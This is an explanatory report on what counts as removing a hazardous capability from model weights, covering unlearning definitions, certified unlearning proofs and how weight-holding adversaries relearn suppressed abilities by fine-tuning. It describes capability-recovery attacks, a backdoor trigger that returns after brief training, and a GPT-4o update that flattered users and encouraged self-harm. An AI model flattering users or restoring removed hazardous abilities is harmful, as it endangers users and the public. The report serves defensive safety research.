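# Defining successful removal of a hazardous capability from model weights

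## What it means for a model to hold a capability, and who might try to restore it

Capability removal is the attempt to take one ability out of a trained AI model while leaving its other abilities in place. Researchers usually treat it as a branch of machine unlearning, the set of methods for making a trained model forget something. This report covers hazardous capabilities, those that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

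In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Whether this counts as successful removal depends on the definition of "removal", and the field has not agreed on one.

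### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The procedure converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights in one layer after another, and produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so the same procedure with random weights produces gibberish.

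Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model a passage, measures how little probability the model gave to the word that really came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for how the error changes as each weight increases, and $\eta$ for a small step size. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of words. Fine-tuning repeats it too, but starts from weights that already work and uses far fewer examples. Developers fine-tune their models to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune them, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

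*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a working definition of a capability as a measurable behaviour on which the model's average score, over many questions and phrasings, is significantly above a baseline. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can draw out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through further training.

A wrong answer or a refusal does not show whether a model lacks a capability or has it but isn't using it. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 held-out questions. They then took candidate answers from a weaker model and asked the refusing model whether each was correct. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing model picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This method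 gave an attacker no advantage, because a majority vote among the weaker model's own guesses did about as well. But a model that retained none of the facts would be very unlikely to pick the correct answers that accurately.

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell a latent capability from an absent one. Proud and Fram weakened a model's ability to write programs in Perl, and in their narrowest edits, eight training examples restored at least half of what the model had lost. Eight examples are too few to teach a model Perl, so the ability must have been mostly there already.

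### Why there is no single place to delete from

Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove from a model because it isn't confined to an identifiable block of weights. Each training step adjusts a great many weights at once, so what the model learns about one virus overlaps with what it learns about cells, other viruses and English grammar. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find an entry and erase it.

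Researchers can find weights that matter more than others for a given fact, but the location of these weights has been a poor guide to where to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, changed stored facts by editing weights outside the places where the usual tracing method located them. To rule out the possibility that the tracing method was simply inaccurate, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose in advance where a model would store certain facts. They took 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and trained a model normally on 90% of them. They then trained it on the remaining 10% while letting only a random tenth of its value vectors (components that other research had linked to factual memory) change. They tried to unlearn those last facts, once by editing that tenth and once by editing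 a different random tenth. Across two models and four unlearning methods, editing the tenth that had been trained on the facts gave no reliable advantage, with every p-value above 0.3.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got a more encouraging result. They planted personal details of invented people in chosen weights of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and checked which weights each unlearning method changed. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of three existing methods scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method given the true locations scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest "forgotten" addresses after further fine-tuning on other people's details, but for numerical details it did no better than the best existing method.

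The two experiments are probably compatible, because Lee and colleagues scored forgetting and retention during unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also looked at what came back afterwards. Editing any of many places in a model can stop it from giving an answer, but editing the right place may make the answer harder to restore. Neither result helps developers much, because both teams decided in advance where the facts would be stored, and developers don't have that information for a normally trained model.

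### Three different jobs called unlearning

Suppose a language model has learned biology from a very large collection of texts. Most are ordinary, such as textbooks, papers on the immune system and reports of vaccine trials. A small part is hazardous because it would materially help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The developer wants to remove the hazardous knowledge from the model and leave the rest intact.

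Developers usually start with a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains the examples whose influence or subject the developer wants to remove, which here would be the hazardous papers. The retain set contains the examples or skills that must survive, which would include ordinary biology and much else. The two sets alone do not determine the aim, and people use "unlearning" for at least three different ones.

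One aim is to undo the influence of particular training examples. It comes from privacy law, where a person asks a company to delete their records. The model should end up as though it had never seen them, which in the strict version means matching a model retrained without them. For the biology model, success would mean that the listed papers no longer had any influence, but this would tell us little about what the model can still do. Bogen and colleagues point out that an image model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man may still draw something very like him, because it generalises from its other training data. The biology model might similarly lose every paper in the forget set and work out some of their content from the textbooks. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call this kind of recombination a basic limit on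 unlearning for safety. They consider privacy the more promising use because the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data.

Removing a capability is a different aim, because the target is something the model can do, whichever documents it learned it from. The forget set is only a sample of the subject. The developer needs the effect to spread from that sample to the rest of hazardous biology but no further, and nothing in the sample marks that limit.

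Suppression makes a model less likely to show a capability that its weights still support. Examples include training the model to refuse and adding a filter that blocks certain answers. Bogen and colleagues observe that most methods presented as unlearning for generative AI are forms of suppression. In some cases, the designers did not intend this. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traced the influence of individual neurons before and after unlearning and found that the methods tended to produce neurons that make the target answer less likely, while the neurons that carried the knowledge stayed in place.

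Suppression may still be good enough. That depends on who is trying to get the capability back, and with what access.

### Who might try to bring it back

A query-only adversary reaches the biology model through a website or a programming interface and sees only its answers. The developer keeps the weights, can screen every question and reply, and can quickly replace the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Clever phrasing can get past refusals, but the developer can keep fixing them, so suppression is a reasonable defence.

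The same access is more dangerous when the adversary can supply some of the missing knowledge. Language models can pick up a new task or concept from text in the prompt, with no change to their weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a toy example. Suppose a model has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer deletes "tiger" perfectly, an adversary can restore it by defining it in one sentence, because the model retains the concepts of cats, size and stripes. Deleting stripes would prevent this but would also remove the zebra. A better unlearning method does not help, because the same definition works equally well on a model that was never trained on tigers. The paper concludes that the developer also needs to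 filter the model's inputs and outputs.

The argument rests on reasoning, not measurement, so it doesn't establish how much of a real hazardous subject someone could restore by supplying context. An adversary gets a lot from the model if they only have to supply a single definition, but little if they have to supply nearly all of the dangerous material.

A weight-holding adversary has a copy of the model's weights on their own machines. *DETER* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a developer modifies a model to suppress its knowledge of some domain and the adversary fine-tunes it on data from that domain. Relearning means fine-tuning an edited model until the removed capability returns, and tamper resistance is how hard that is to do. The weight-holding adversary can also do everything the other two adversaries can, without facing filters or risking the loss of an account.

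Developers sometimes try to bring out a model's hazardous capabilities themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported an attempt to make the company's downloadable model, gpt-oss, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its "High" capability level for biological risk. Such a test estimates what a determined person with the weights could get the model to do, which can be far more than the released model does for an ordinary user.

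### Why open weights put the weight-holding adversary first

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it. Epoch AI, which tracks these models in *Open-weight models*, puts their average lag behind the best closed models at four months since January 2026.

Open release removes most of the defences that work against an adversary who can only query the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that users can easily switch off any filter shipped with the weights, that nobody can monitor use centrally, and that no developer can reliably recall copies already released. People were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month. This leaves only whatever protection is built into the weights, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo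 that in any model. Proud and Fram add that an adversary with sufficient computing power could ignore the edited weights and train a model from scratch. A developer can therefore make recovery more expensive but cannot rule it out.

The amount of computing needed to restore a capability varies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning with little computing can often undo protections added after training. Data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data, often takes significantly more computing to reverse. Yet in the protein models that the institute tested, filtering did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning either.

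All of this assumes that the adversary starts from the edited weights. Suppose the developer publishes the biology model in March, runs an alarming test in May and publishes an edited version in June. An adversary who kept the March file can use that instead, so the edit doesn't make their work any harder, however thorough it was. The same is true if someone steals the original weights, or if the developer releases the raw pretrained model alongside the edited one. Removal can protect an open-weight model only if it comes before the first release. Even then, an unedited open model with similar skills from another company would undo much of the benefit.

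### What a definition of removal has to do

A developer who announces that a hazardous capability is gone needs a definition of removal. The definition must be meaningful, so that a model that meets it poses less risk than before, and achievable, so that some procedure can meet it while preserving the model's useful skills.

A definition of removal can easily be achievable or meaningful if it doesn't have to be both. "The model no longer answers questions from the forget set" is achievable, and may have some value against an adversary who can only query the model, but an adversary who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. A low score on WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has the same weakness if nobody has tried to bring the score back up. "Nobody can ever recover the capability from these weights" would be very meaningful, but no procedure can achieve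 it. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers would satisfy almost any definition that considered only the hazard, but it would leave no usable model to release.

For the biology model, the two demands conflict because some material has both beneficial and harmful uses. An account of how a virus enters a cell can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. If the developer removes only the most explicit papers, the model may reconstruct the hazardous knowledge from what is left, but removing everything that could contribute to it would also remove much of virology.

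## Removal as indistinguishability from a model retrained without the data

The oldest definition of unlearning compares the edited model with the retrained reference, the model that the same training procedure would have produced without the forget set. If nobody can tell the two apart, the hazardous papers have no remaining effect on the edited model, and the developer of the biology model can call them removed. The developer doesn't need to list everything that the model must no longer be able to do, which is useful because such a list would have gaps.

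### From matching predictions to matching probabilities

Cao and Yang named the field in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted to remove a user's record, or an example that an attacker had planted, from a trained system without retraining it from scratch. Retraining one detector of malicious JavaScript to forget a single sample took over a day, while their method took less than a second. The method suits programs that use the training data only through a few sums. For example, a naive Bayes classifier sorts files into malicious and harmless using counts, such as the number of malicious files that contain a certain feature. To forget one file, the program subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the probabilities, which gives exactly the classifier that retraining without the file would have given.

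Cao and Yang measured how completely a system had forgotten data by the share of test inputs on which the edited system and the retrained one made the same prediction. A spam filter reached 99.4%. They argued that if the predictions match on every possible input, nobody can discover the deleted data, even by inspecting the model. This holds for the naive Bayes classifier, whose edited and retrained versions consist of the same numbers, but not for neural networks, because very different weights can give the same predictions.

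Retraining a neural network twice produces two different models, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if the result agreed with any one of the models that retraining could produce. This standard is too lenient for a hazardous capability. If one retrained model in a million happened to be dangerous, a procedure that returned that model every time would pass.

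Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, dealt with this by comparing probabilities. One of them had received an email from UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and medical records, reporting that some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Their definition of exact deletion, written here for a whole forget set, is

$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, F) \in S\,] = \Pr[\,A(D \setminus F) \in S\,] \quad \text{for every set } S$$

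Here $D$ is the training data, $F$ is the forget set, and $D \setminus F$ is the remaining data. $A$ is the training procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D \setminus F)$ is a reference model retrained without $F$. $U$ is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the data and the forget set and returns edited weights. $S$ is any set of possible weight settings, and $\Pr$ is the probability over the random choices in training and editing.

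For every set $S$ of weight settings, the edited model must be exactly as likely to fall in $S$ as a retrained one. $S$ could be all the settings that answer a certain question about toxins correctly, or all those that contain some telltale pattern. The condition rules out the lenient reading, because a model that retraining produces one time in a million must also result from editing one time in a million.

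Ginart and colleagues also counted any stored working data as part of the model, so a developer could not satisfy the equation by moving traces of the deleted data into a separate file. They pointed out that retraining from scratch without the deleted data satisfies the definition for every training procedure, so the definition is achievable in principle. The research problem is to meet it with less computation.

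### What epsilon and delta allow

Few procedures short of retraining can match the probabilities exactly. Relaxing the requirement to numerical closeness between edited and retrained weights is not enough, as Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) showed with a simple case in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Suppose that each example in a data set switches on one input that no other example uses. A linear model trained with the usual penalty on large weights will put a non-zero weight on an input only if the data contained its example. If a removal procedure shrinks this weight to 0.001, the result is very close to the retrained value of zero, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was in the data.

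Guo and colleagues instead put a limit on how far the probabilities could differ. In the form now standard, a procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $S$,

$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, F) \in S\,] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\,A(D \setminus F) \in S\,] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the edited and retrained models swapped. This is weight-space indistinguishability. The form comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results from a data set without exposing any one person's record.

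Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the edited model can be at most about 11% more likely than a retrained one to fall in any given set of models, and at $\varepsilon = 1$, it can be up to about 2.7 times as likely. Delta ($\delta$) allows for outright failure. With $\delta = 0.01$, a developer could retrain perfectly 99 times out of 100, publish the unchanged original the other time, and still satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$, so $\delta$ has to be very small for a dangerous capability. When both are zero, the definition reduces to exact deletion.

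Guo and colleagues wrote their definition for the removal of a single example. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) extended it to any forget set up to a stated size, and *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) covered long sequences of additions and deletions. Both papers also changed the reference slightly. Sekhari and colleagues take a model trained without the forget set and run the unlearning procedure on it with nothing to delete. Neel and colleagues pass both the edited and retrained models through a final publishing step, which can add random noise.

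The change means the developer doesn't have to add noise during ordinary training, but it creates a loophole. An unlearning procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would pass the test of Sekhari and colleagues perfectly, because the test would compare random numbers with random numbers. Both papers close the loophole with a separate accuracy requirement. Under the version of Guo and colleagues, the procedure would fail even without that requirement, because its output would be compared with a retrained model, which isn't random numbers.

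A game makes the size of $\varepsilon$ easier to judge. An examiner tosses a fair coin and gives an adversary either an edited model or a retrained one. The adversary may study the weights in any way and for any length of time, and must then guess which it is. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the chance that the adversary answers "edited" when the model is edited, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the chance of the same answer when it is retrained. Taking $S$ to be all the weights that draw the answer "edited", and then all the weights that draw the answer "retrained", the definition gives

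$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad 1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

Adding these and rearranging gives a limit on how well any test can do:

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

An adversary who guesses at random gets a difference of 0, and one who always judges correctly gets 1. If $\delta$ is negligible, the limit is about 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$, which would let the adversary win up to 73% of the games. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the limit is about 0.9, so an unlearning guarantee with a large $\varepsilon$ can be valid and still barely limit the adversary.

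Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, use a related game in which the adversary always receives an edited model and must decide whether certain examples came from the forget set or from data not used in training. Their limit on the adversary's advantage is exactly twice the one above. This is because the game in effect compares two edited models, one trained on the examples and then edited to remove them, and one never trained on them and edited to remove others. Each can differ from the shared retrained reference by the full amount. Retraining gives the adversary an advantage of exactly zero, as a sound measure should.

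Tu and colleagues also ran the game with real attacks on image classifiers. Against a model that had undergone no unlearning, the best attacks gained an advantage of only about 0.41 out of 1, and the researchers attribute this partly to the weakness of current attacks. A developer whose own attacks fail has therefore not shown that better ones would fail too. The definition limits the advantage of every possible adversary, so only a proof can establish that a model meets it.

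### Why the guarantee survives fine-tuning

The weight-holding adversary of the previous section wants to restore the capability and doesn't care whether the model was edited or retrained. But an attack that restores a capability has the same structure as a test that tells two models apart. Both take the weights as input, compute on them, and end in one outcome or another.

Fix an attack, such as fine-tuning on a particular collection of texts with a particular amount of computing. Call it a success if the resulting model scores above some level on a test of hazardous biology. Now let $S$ be the collection of all weight settings from which this attack succeeds. The definition applies to every collection of weight settings, so it applies to this one:

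$$p_{\text{edited}} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, p_{\text{reference}} + \delta$$

Here $p_{\text{edited}}$ is the probability that the attack succeeds on the edited model, and $p_{\text{reference}}$ is the probability that the same attack succeeds on a retrained one. If the attack makes random choices, such as the order of the fine-tuning examples, the inequality holds for each possible set of choices and therefore for their average. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishability still holds after any further processing, random or not.

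Suppose the attack succeeds on 5% of retrained models and $\delta$ is negligible. Its success rate on the edited model is then at most 5.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and at most 13.6% at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the bound exceeds 100%, so the inequality is useless.

This result needs only one direction of the definition. An edited model must not be much more likely than a retrained one to have weights in a dangerous set, but it can safely be less likely. The approximate definition that Ginart and colleagues sketch in their appendix is one-sided in this way and would be enough.

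The best argument for defining removal by comparison with retraining is that the derivation holds for any attack. It covers fine-tuning methods not yet invented, as well as adversaries who merge the model with another, compress it or train a new model on its answers. A thousand attempts on the same file count as one large attack, provided that $p_{\text{reference}}$ also allows a thousand attempts. The developer doesn't have to foresee these attacks or write a list of forbidden questions.

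The same inequality, applied in the other direction, protects performance on the retain set. If retrained models nearly always pass an exam in ordinary immunology, the edited model must usually pass it too. The definition also rules out removing too much. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the edited model should still answer any question from the forget set that a retrained model can work out from its other data. A player in the distinguishing game could identify an edited model that got all of these questions wrong.

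These probabilities, however, describe the whole process of training and editing, before the final weights are known. A developer publishes one set of weights, and a deterministic attack either works on those weights or doesn't. A 5% success rate on the reference means that an attack would work on about one retrained model in twenty, and it might work on that model every time.

Hsu and colleagues report an apparent counterexample. They altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice, and the edited model sometimes still recognised them when a retrained model did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, this happened for over 7% of the forgotten images. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable even for models that meet the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition.

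The result doesn't break the inequality, because it compares one edited model with one retrained model, while the inequality compares how often an outcome occurs across all the models each process could produce. Two models retrained with different random starts would also disagree about some altered images, even though neither was trained on the originals. Two draws from the same distribution can differ, but Hsu and colleagues treat perfect indistinguishability as if it made the edited and retrained models identical. Their finding is a good reason not to judge removal from a single pair of models.

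### What the adversary must not know

The derivation holds only if the adversary's other knowledge is independent of the random choices made in training and editing. Textbooks, a private collection of hazardous papers and a full description of the unlearning procedure all meet this condition, because they would be the same whichever model the developer released. Knowing the random numbers used in the procedure would violate it. For example, if a developer hid the last traces of the forget set under random noise, an adversary who learned the noise could subtract it.

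The original weights break the condition too, even when deletion is exact, because the edited weights were computed from them and comparing the two can reveal what was deleted. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, using simple classifiers for which deletion matches retraining exactly. Their attack tried to identify the deleted examples. With the new model alone, it did no better than chance. With both the old and new models, it scored 0.953 for batches of 250 deleted examples and 0.9998 for a single deleted example, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

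Neel and colleagues partly protect privacy by adding enough noise to the models they publish that someone who compares the models from before and after a deletion still learns little about any one person. This doesn't help with a hazardous capability, because an adversary who has the original weights can use them.

Some of Neel and colleagues' procedures are efficient only because the developer saves a secret version of the model, without the noise, and starts from it at the next deletion. The guarantee covers the published weights but not the saved ones. Neel and colleagues call a procedure "perfect" if the saved version would also meet the definition. People who download an open-weight model see only the published weights, so the saved version does not weaken the guarantee against them unless someone steals it.

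A developer can also breach the condition in a less obvious way, by looking at the trained model before choosing which data to delete. Ginart and colleagues assume in their basic definition that this choice is made without looking at the model. Gupta, Jung and colleagues, in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), note that most earlier guarantees for sequences of deletions in models like neural networks held only under this assumption. It can fail because people may well ask for deletion after seeing what a published model reveals about them.

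Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example in which each step of the deletion is correct, but the edited model is not distributed like a retrained one. Suppose a model is built around a few training images picked at random, and the finished model reveals which ones. If a person then asks to delete only other images, all of the picked images stay in place, whereas retraining would have picked again at random from the images that remained.

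Removing a capability is nearly always adaptive in this way. A developer trains the biology model, tests it, finds that it contains too much information about toxins, and assembles a forget set on toxins. The test might have identified viruses instead if the random choices in training had been different. A guarantee that holds only for forget sets chosen in advance would therefore not strictly apply. Ginart and colleagues define a stronger, "robust" guarantee that holds regardless of who chooses the data and what they know about the model, which is the version a developer of open-weight models would need.

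### Why matching outputs is not enough

Nobody can directly estimate probabilities over billions of weights, which makes comparing the models' outputs an attractive alternative. The definition itself has sometimes changed in this way. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) presents the definition of Guo and colleagues but applies the inequality to the model's output on each input instead of to the model itself. This replaces weight-space indistinguishability with output-space indistinguishability, which requires the edited model to answer like the retrained reference, whatever its weights contain.

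Hsu and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which the developer picks a measurement that an adversary might make and checks that the edited and retrained models give similar results. The measurement can be accuracy on the forget set or the time the model takes to relearn it. Relearning time is a suitable kind of measurement for an adversary who can fine-tune, but similar times under one relearning method don't show that times would be similar under another.

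Output-space indistinguishability works well against an adversary who can only query the model. If the full pattern of outputs is indistinguishable, the fine-tuning argument also holds with "outputs" in place of "weights". The version of Mercuri and colleagues, which checks one input at a time, is weaker because a series of questions might reveal what no single question does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove with a simple construction that output-space indistinguishability offers no protection against someone who holds the weights.

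They start from any model whose outputs would satisfy an examiner and add to its hidden layer all the features of the original, unedited model, joined to the output by weights of zero. In the simplest case, the combined model computes

$$y(x) = w \cdot h(x) + v \cdot u(x), \qquad v = 0$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the features that a retrained model would have, $u(x)$ for those that the original model had learned from the forget set, and $w$ and $v$ for the weights that connect them to the output $y$. Because $v$ is zero, the forbidden features have no effect on any answer. No test of outputs can find them, however many questions it includes.

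A model whose old features are merely disconnected and a model that never had them give identical answers to every question, but they respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning. Each training step changes $v$ in proportion to the error in the output multiplied by $u(x)$. In the first model $u(x)$ is not zero, so the first step on relevant examples starts to reconnect the old features. The second model would have to build those features from the examples, which usually takes far more data.

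Trained networks can behave this way even when no one designed them to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. They then edited only the network's last layer, using a tenth of the poisoned training images as the forget set. The trigger's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the earlier layers still stored the trigger, and it worked again after one to ten training steps. In a clean model that received the same training, the success rate stayed near zero.

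### The edited model is only as safe as the reference

In the same experiment, the reference model, a classifier retrained from scratch on the remaining data, still had a trigger success rate of 76–100%, because the forget set had missed nine-tenths of the poisoned images. A procedure that satisfied the definition perfectly would have reproduced that result. The superficial edit produced better outputs than the reference and would have failed the definition for that reason.

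In the fine-tuning inequality, this appears as a large $p_{\text{reference}}$. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of retrained biology models, perhaps because the textbooks in the retain set supply most of the information it needs. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the inequality limits the attack's success probability on the edited model to 2.45, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.995.

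The definition also limits how often the attack can fail on the edited model, because it applies to the set of weights from which the attack fails. The attack fails on 10% of retrained models, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ it can fail on the edited model at most 27% of the time and must succeed at least 73% of the time. Requiring a closer match to the retrained models, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, raises that minimum to 89%.

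None of this is a flaw in the definition as a standard for deleting data. Ginart and colleagues distinguish deletion from privacy, noting that even an algorithm that printed its whole data set could support perfect deletion, as long as the printout omitted the deleted record. For a capability, the developer can make the reference model safer by excluding more data from its training, if anyone can identify what to exclude.

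Weight-space indistinguishability accounts for adversaries who can fine-tune the model, which few other definitions do, but it allows the edited model to be as dangerous as the retrained reference model. To measure that danger, the developer would have to train the reference model and attack it. If it turned out to be safe, the developer could release it instead of the edited model.

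## Removal as a certified mathematical guarantee

A certified unlearning procedure has a proof, under stated assumptions, that it meets the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound. The limit on fine-tuning attacks holds wherever the proof applies. Researchers are looking for procedures that need less compute than retraining and have a guarantee almost as good. They have found some for simple models, but the results for neural networks are much more limited.

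### A proof for linear models

Guo and colleagues worked with linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by one weight and add up the results. With a suitable measure of error and a penalty on large weights, the training error of such a model is shaped like a bowl. It has a single lowest point, and training ends there. Deleting examples changes the bowl a little, and a Newton step estimates where the new lowest point lies:

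$$\theta^- = \theta^* + H^{-1} g$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the trained weights, $g$ the deleted examples' contribution to the slope of the error at $\theta^*$, and $H$ the curvature of the error on the remaining data. At $\theta^*$ the slopes from all the examples sum to zero. Removing the deleted examples therefore leaves a slope of $-g$, and dividing by the curvature gives the distance to the new lowest point.

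Suppose a model with a single weight and no penalty must fit the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the smallest total squared error, so $\theta^*$ is their average, 5. To delete the 9, the developer needs the slope of its squared error at 5, which is $2(5-9) = -8$, and the curvature from the other two numbers, which is 4. The step moves the weight to $5 - 8/4 = 3$, the average of 2 and 4. With squared errors the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step always gives exactly the same weight as retraining.

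With other measures of error, such as the one in logistic regression, the curvature varies and the step misses slightly. The slope at the landing point shows by how much, because at the true lowest point it would be zero. Guo and colleagues proved that after deleting $m$ of $n$ examples at once, this leftover slope is at most

$$r = \frac{4\gamma C^2 m^2}{\lambda^2 (n-m)}$$

where $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature can change, $C$ limits the slope from any one example, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

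Even a tiny leftover slope may point in a direction that gives away the deleted example, so the procedure also needs noise. Guo and colleagues put it into the training error, by adding a term $b \cdot \theta$ with a random vector $b$. This tilts the whole bowl at random. Suppose that a deletion then leaves a slope of $u$. The edited weights are exactly the lowest point of a bowl with the tilt $b - u$, so retraining would have produced the very same weights if it had drawn a slightly different tilt. If the random tilts vary much more than the length of $u$, the two draws are almost equally likely, which is what the definition demands. For normally distributed tilts, the standard deviation in each direction has to be

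$$\sigma = \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

The developer must choose this noise before anyone asks for a deletion, so the amount it can hide is fixed. Each deletion adds its leftover slope to a running total, and the developer has to retrain when the total exceeds that amount. Atypical examples, such as oddly drawn digits, changed the model most and were the hardest to remove.

In one test, Guo and colleagues classified a million photographs of scenes. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, they could delete over 10,000 photographs before retraining, but supporting that many deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. But the procedure edited only a linear layer on top of a large image network that others had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The certificate holds because that network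 was not trained on the photographs to be deleted. In the biology model, the hazardous papers shaped the network itself, so editing a layer on top would not certify their removal.

### Extending the proof to neural networks

The error of a neural network has many valleys, ridges and flat stretches, so a Newton step can go badly wrong. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, split the problem in two. The developer first estimates the retrained weights, with a proven limit $\Delta$ on the distance between the estimate and the real thing. Then the developer adds normally distributed noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of

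$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

Finding $\Delta$ is the hard part. Where the surface is nearly flat, the Newton step divides by almost nothing and could land anywhere, so Zhang and colleagues add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature. The retrained model might also lie in some distant valley. To rule that out, they force training to keep the total length of the weight vector below a limit $R$. The resulting bound is

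$$\Delta = \frac{2R(MR + \lambda)}{\lambda + \lambda_{\min}}$$

where $M$ limits how fast the curvature can change and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature in any direction at the trained weights. The proof does not require a bowl-shaped error. It does require that $M$ exists and is known, that $\lambda$ exceeds the largest curvature, and that training reaches the lowest point allowed by the limit on length. A further version lets training stop early if the remaining slope is below a known value. Zhang and colleagues also have a faster approximation of the Newton step, which adds another term to the bound.

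This extension has a serious weakness. Two weight vectors shorter than $R$ can never be more than $2R$ apart. The formula gives a value below $2R$ only if $\lambda_{\min}$ is greater than $MR$, and in a neural network $\lambda_{\min}$ is usually zero or negative. The developer could therefore usually skip the Newton step, keep the original weights, and prove the same guarantee with no more noise.

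In an experiment with a network that classified small pictures from CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set $R$ to 20, so the distance could not exceed 40. Their best bound was 43.8, which is looser than that limit, and the distance they measured was about 26. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, a $\Delta$ of 43.8 requires noise of roughly 420 on every weight. They added noise of only 0.001, and after deleting 1,000 examples the network kept its test score of about 83 out of 100. Their reported guarantees have an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 5,000 and a $\delta$ between 0.1 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 100$ the permitted ratio of probabilities is above $10^{43}$, and at $\delta = 1$ any two models satisfy the definition. Even these figures are uncertain, because nobody could measure $M$ and the researchers set it to 1.

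Removing one assumption tends to introduce others. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) deals with a developer who no longer has the training data, as would be the case for a company editing somebody else's open-weight model. The procedure estimates the curvature from similar data and adds more noise the less similar the data are. However, it again requires a bowl-shaped error, as well as knowledge of how far the substitute data differ from the originals. In practice the developer has to estimate that difference, which weakens the guarantee.

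Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, got much better results by fine-tuning the original model on the retain set instead of estimating the retrained weights. At each step, they add noise and cap the size of either the update or the weights. The steps never use the forget set, so each one further obscures its influence on the model. The proof depends only on operations the developer carries out, not on assumptions about the shape of the error.

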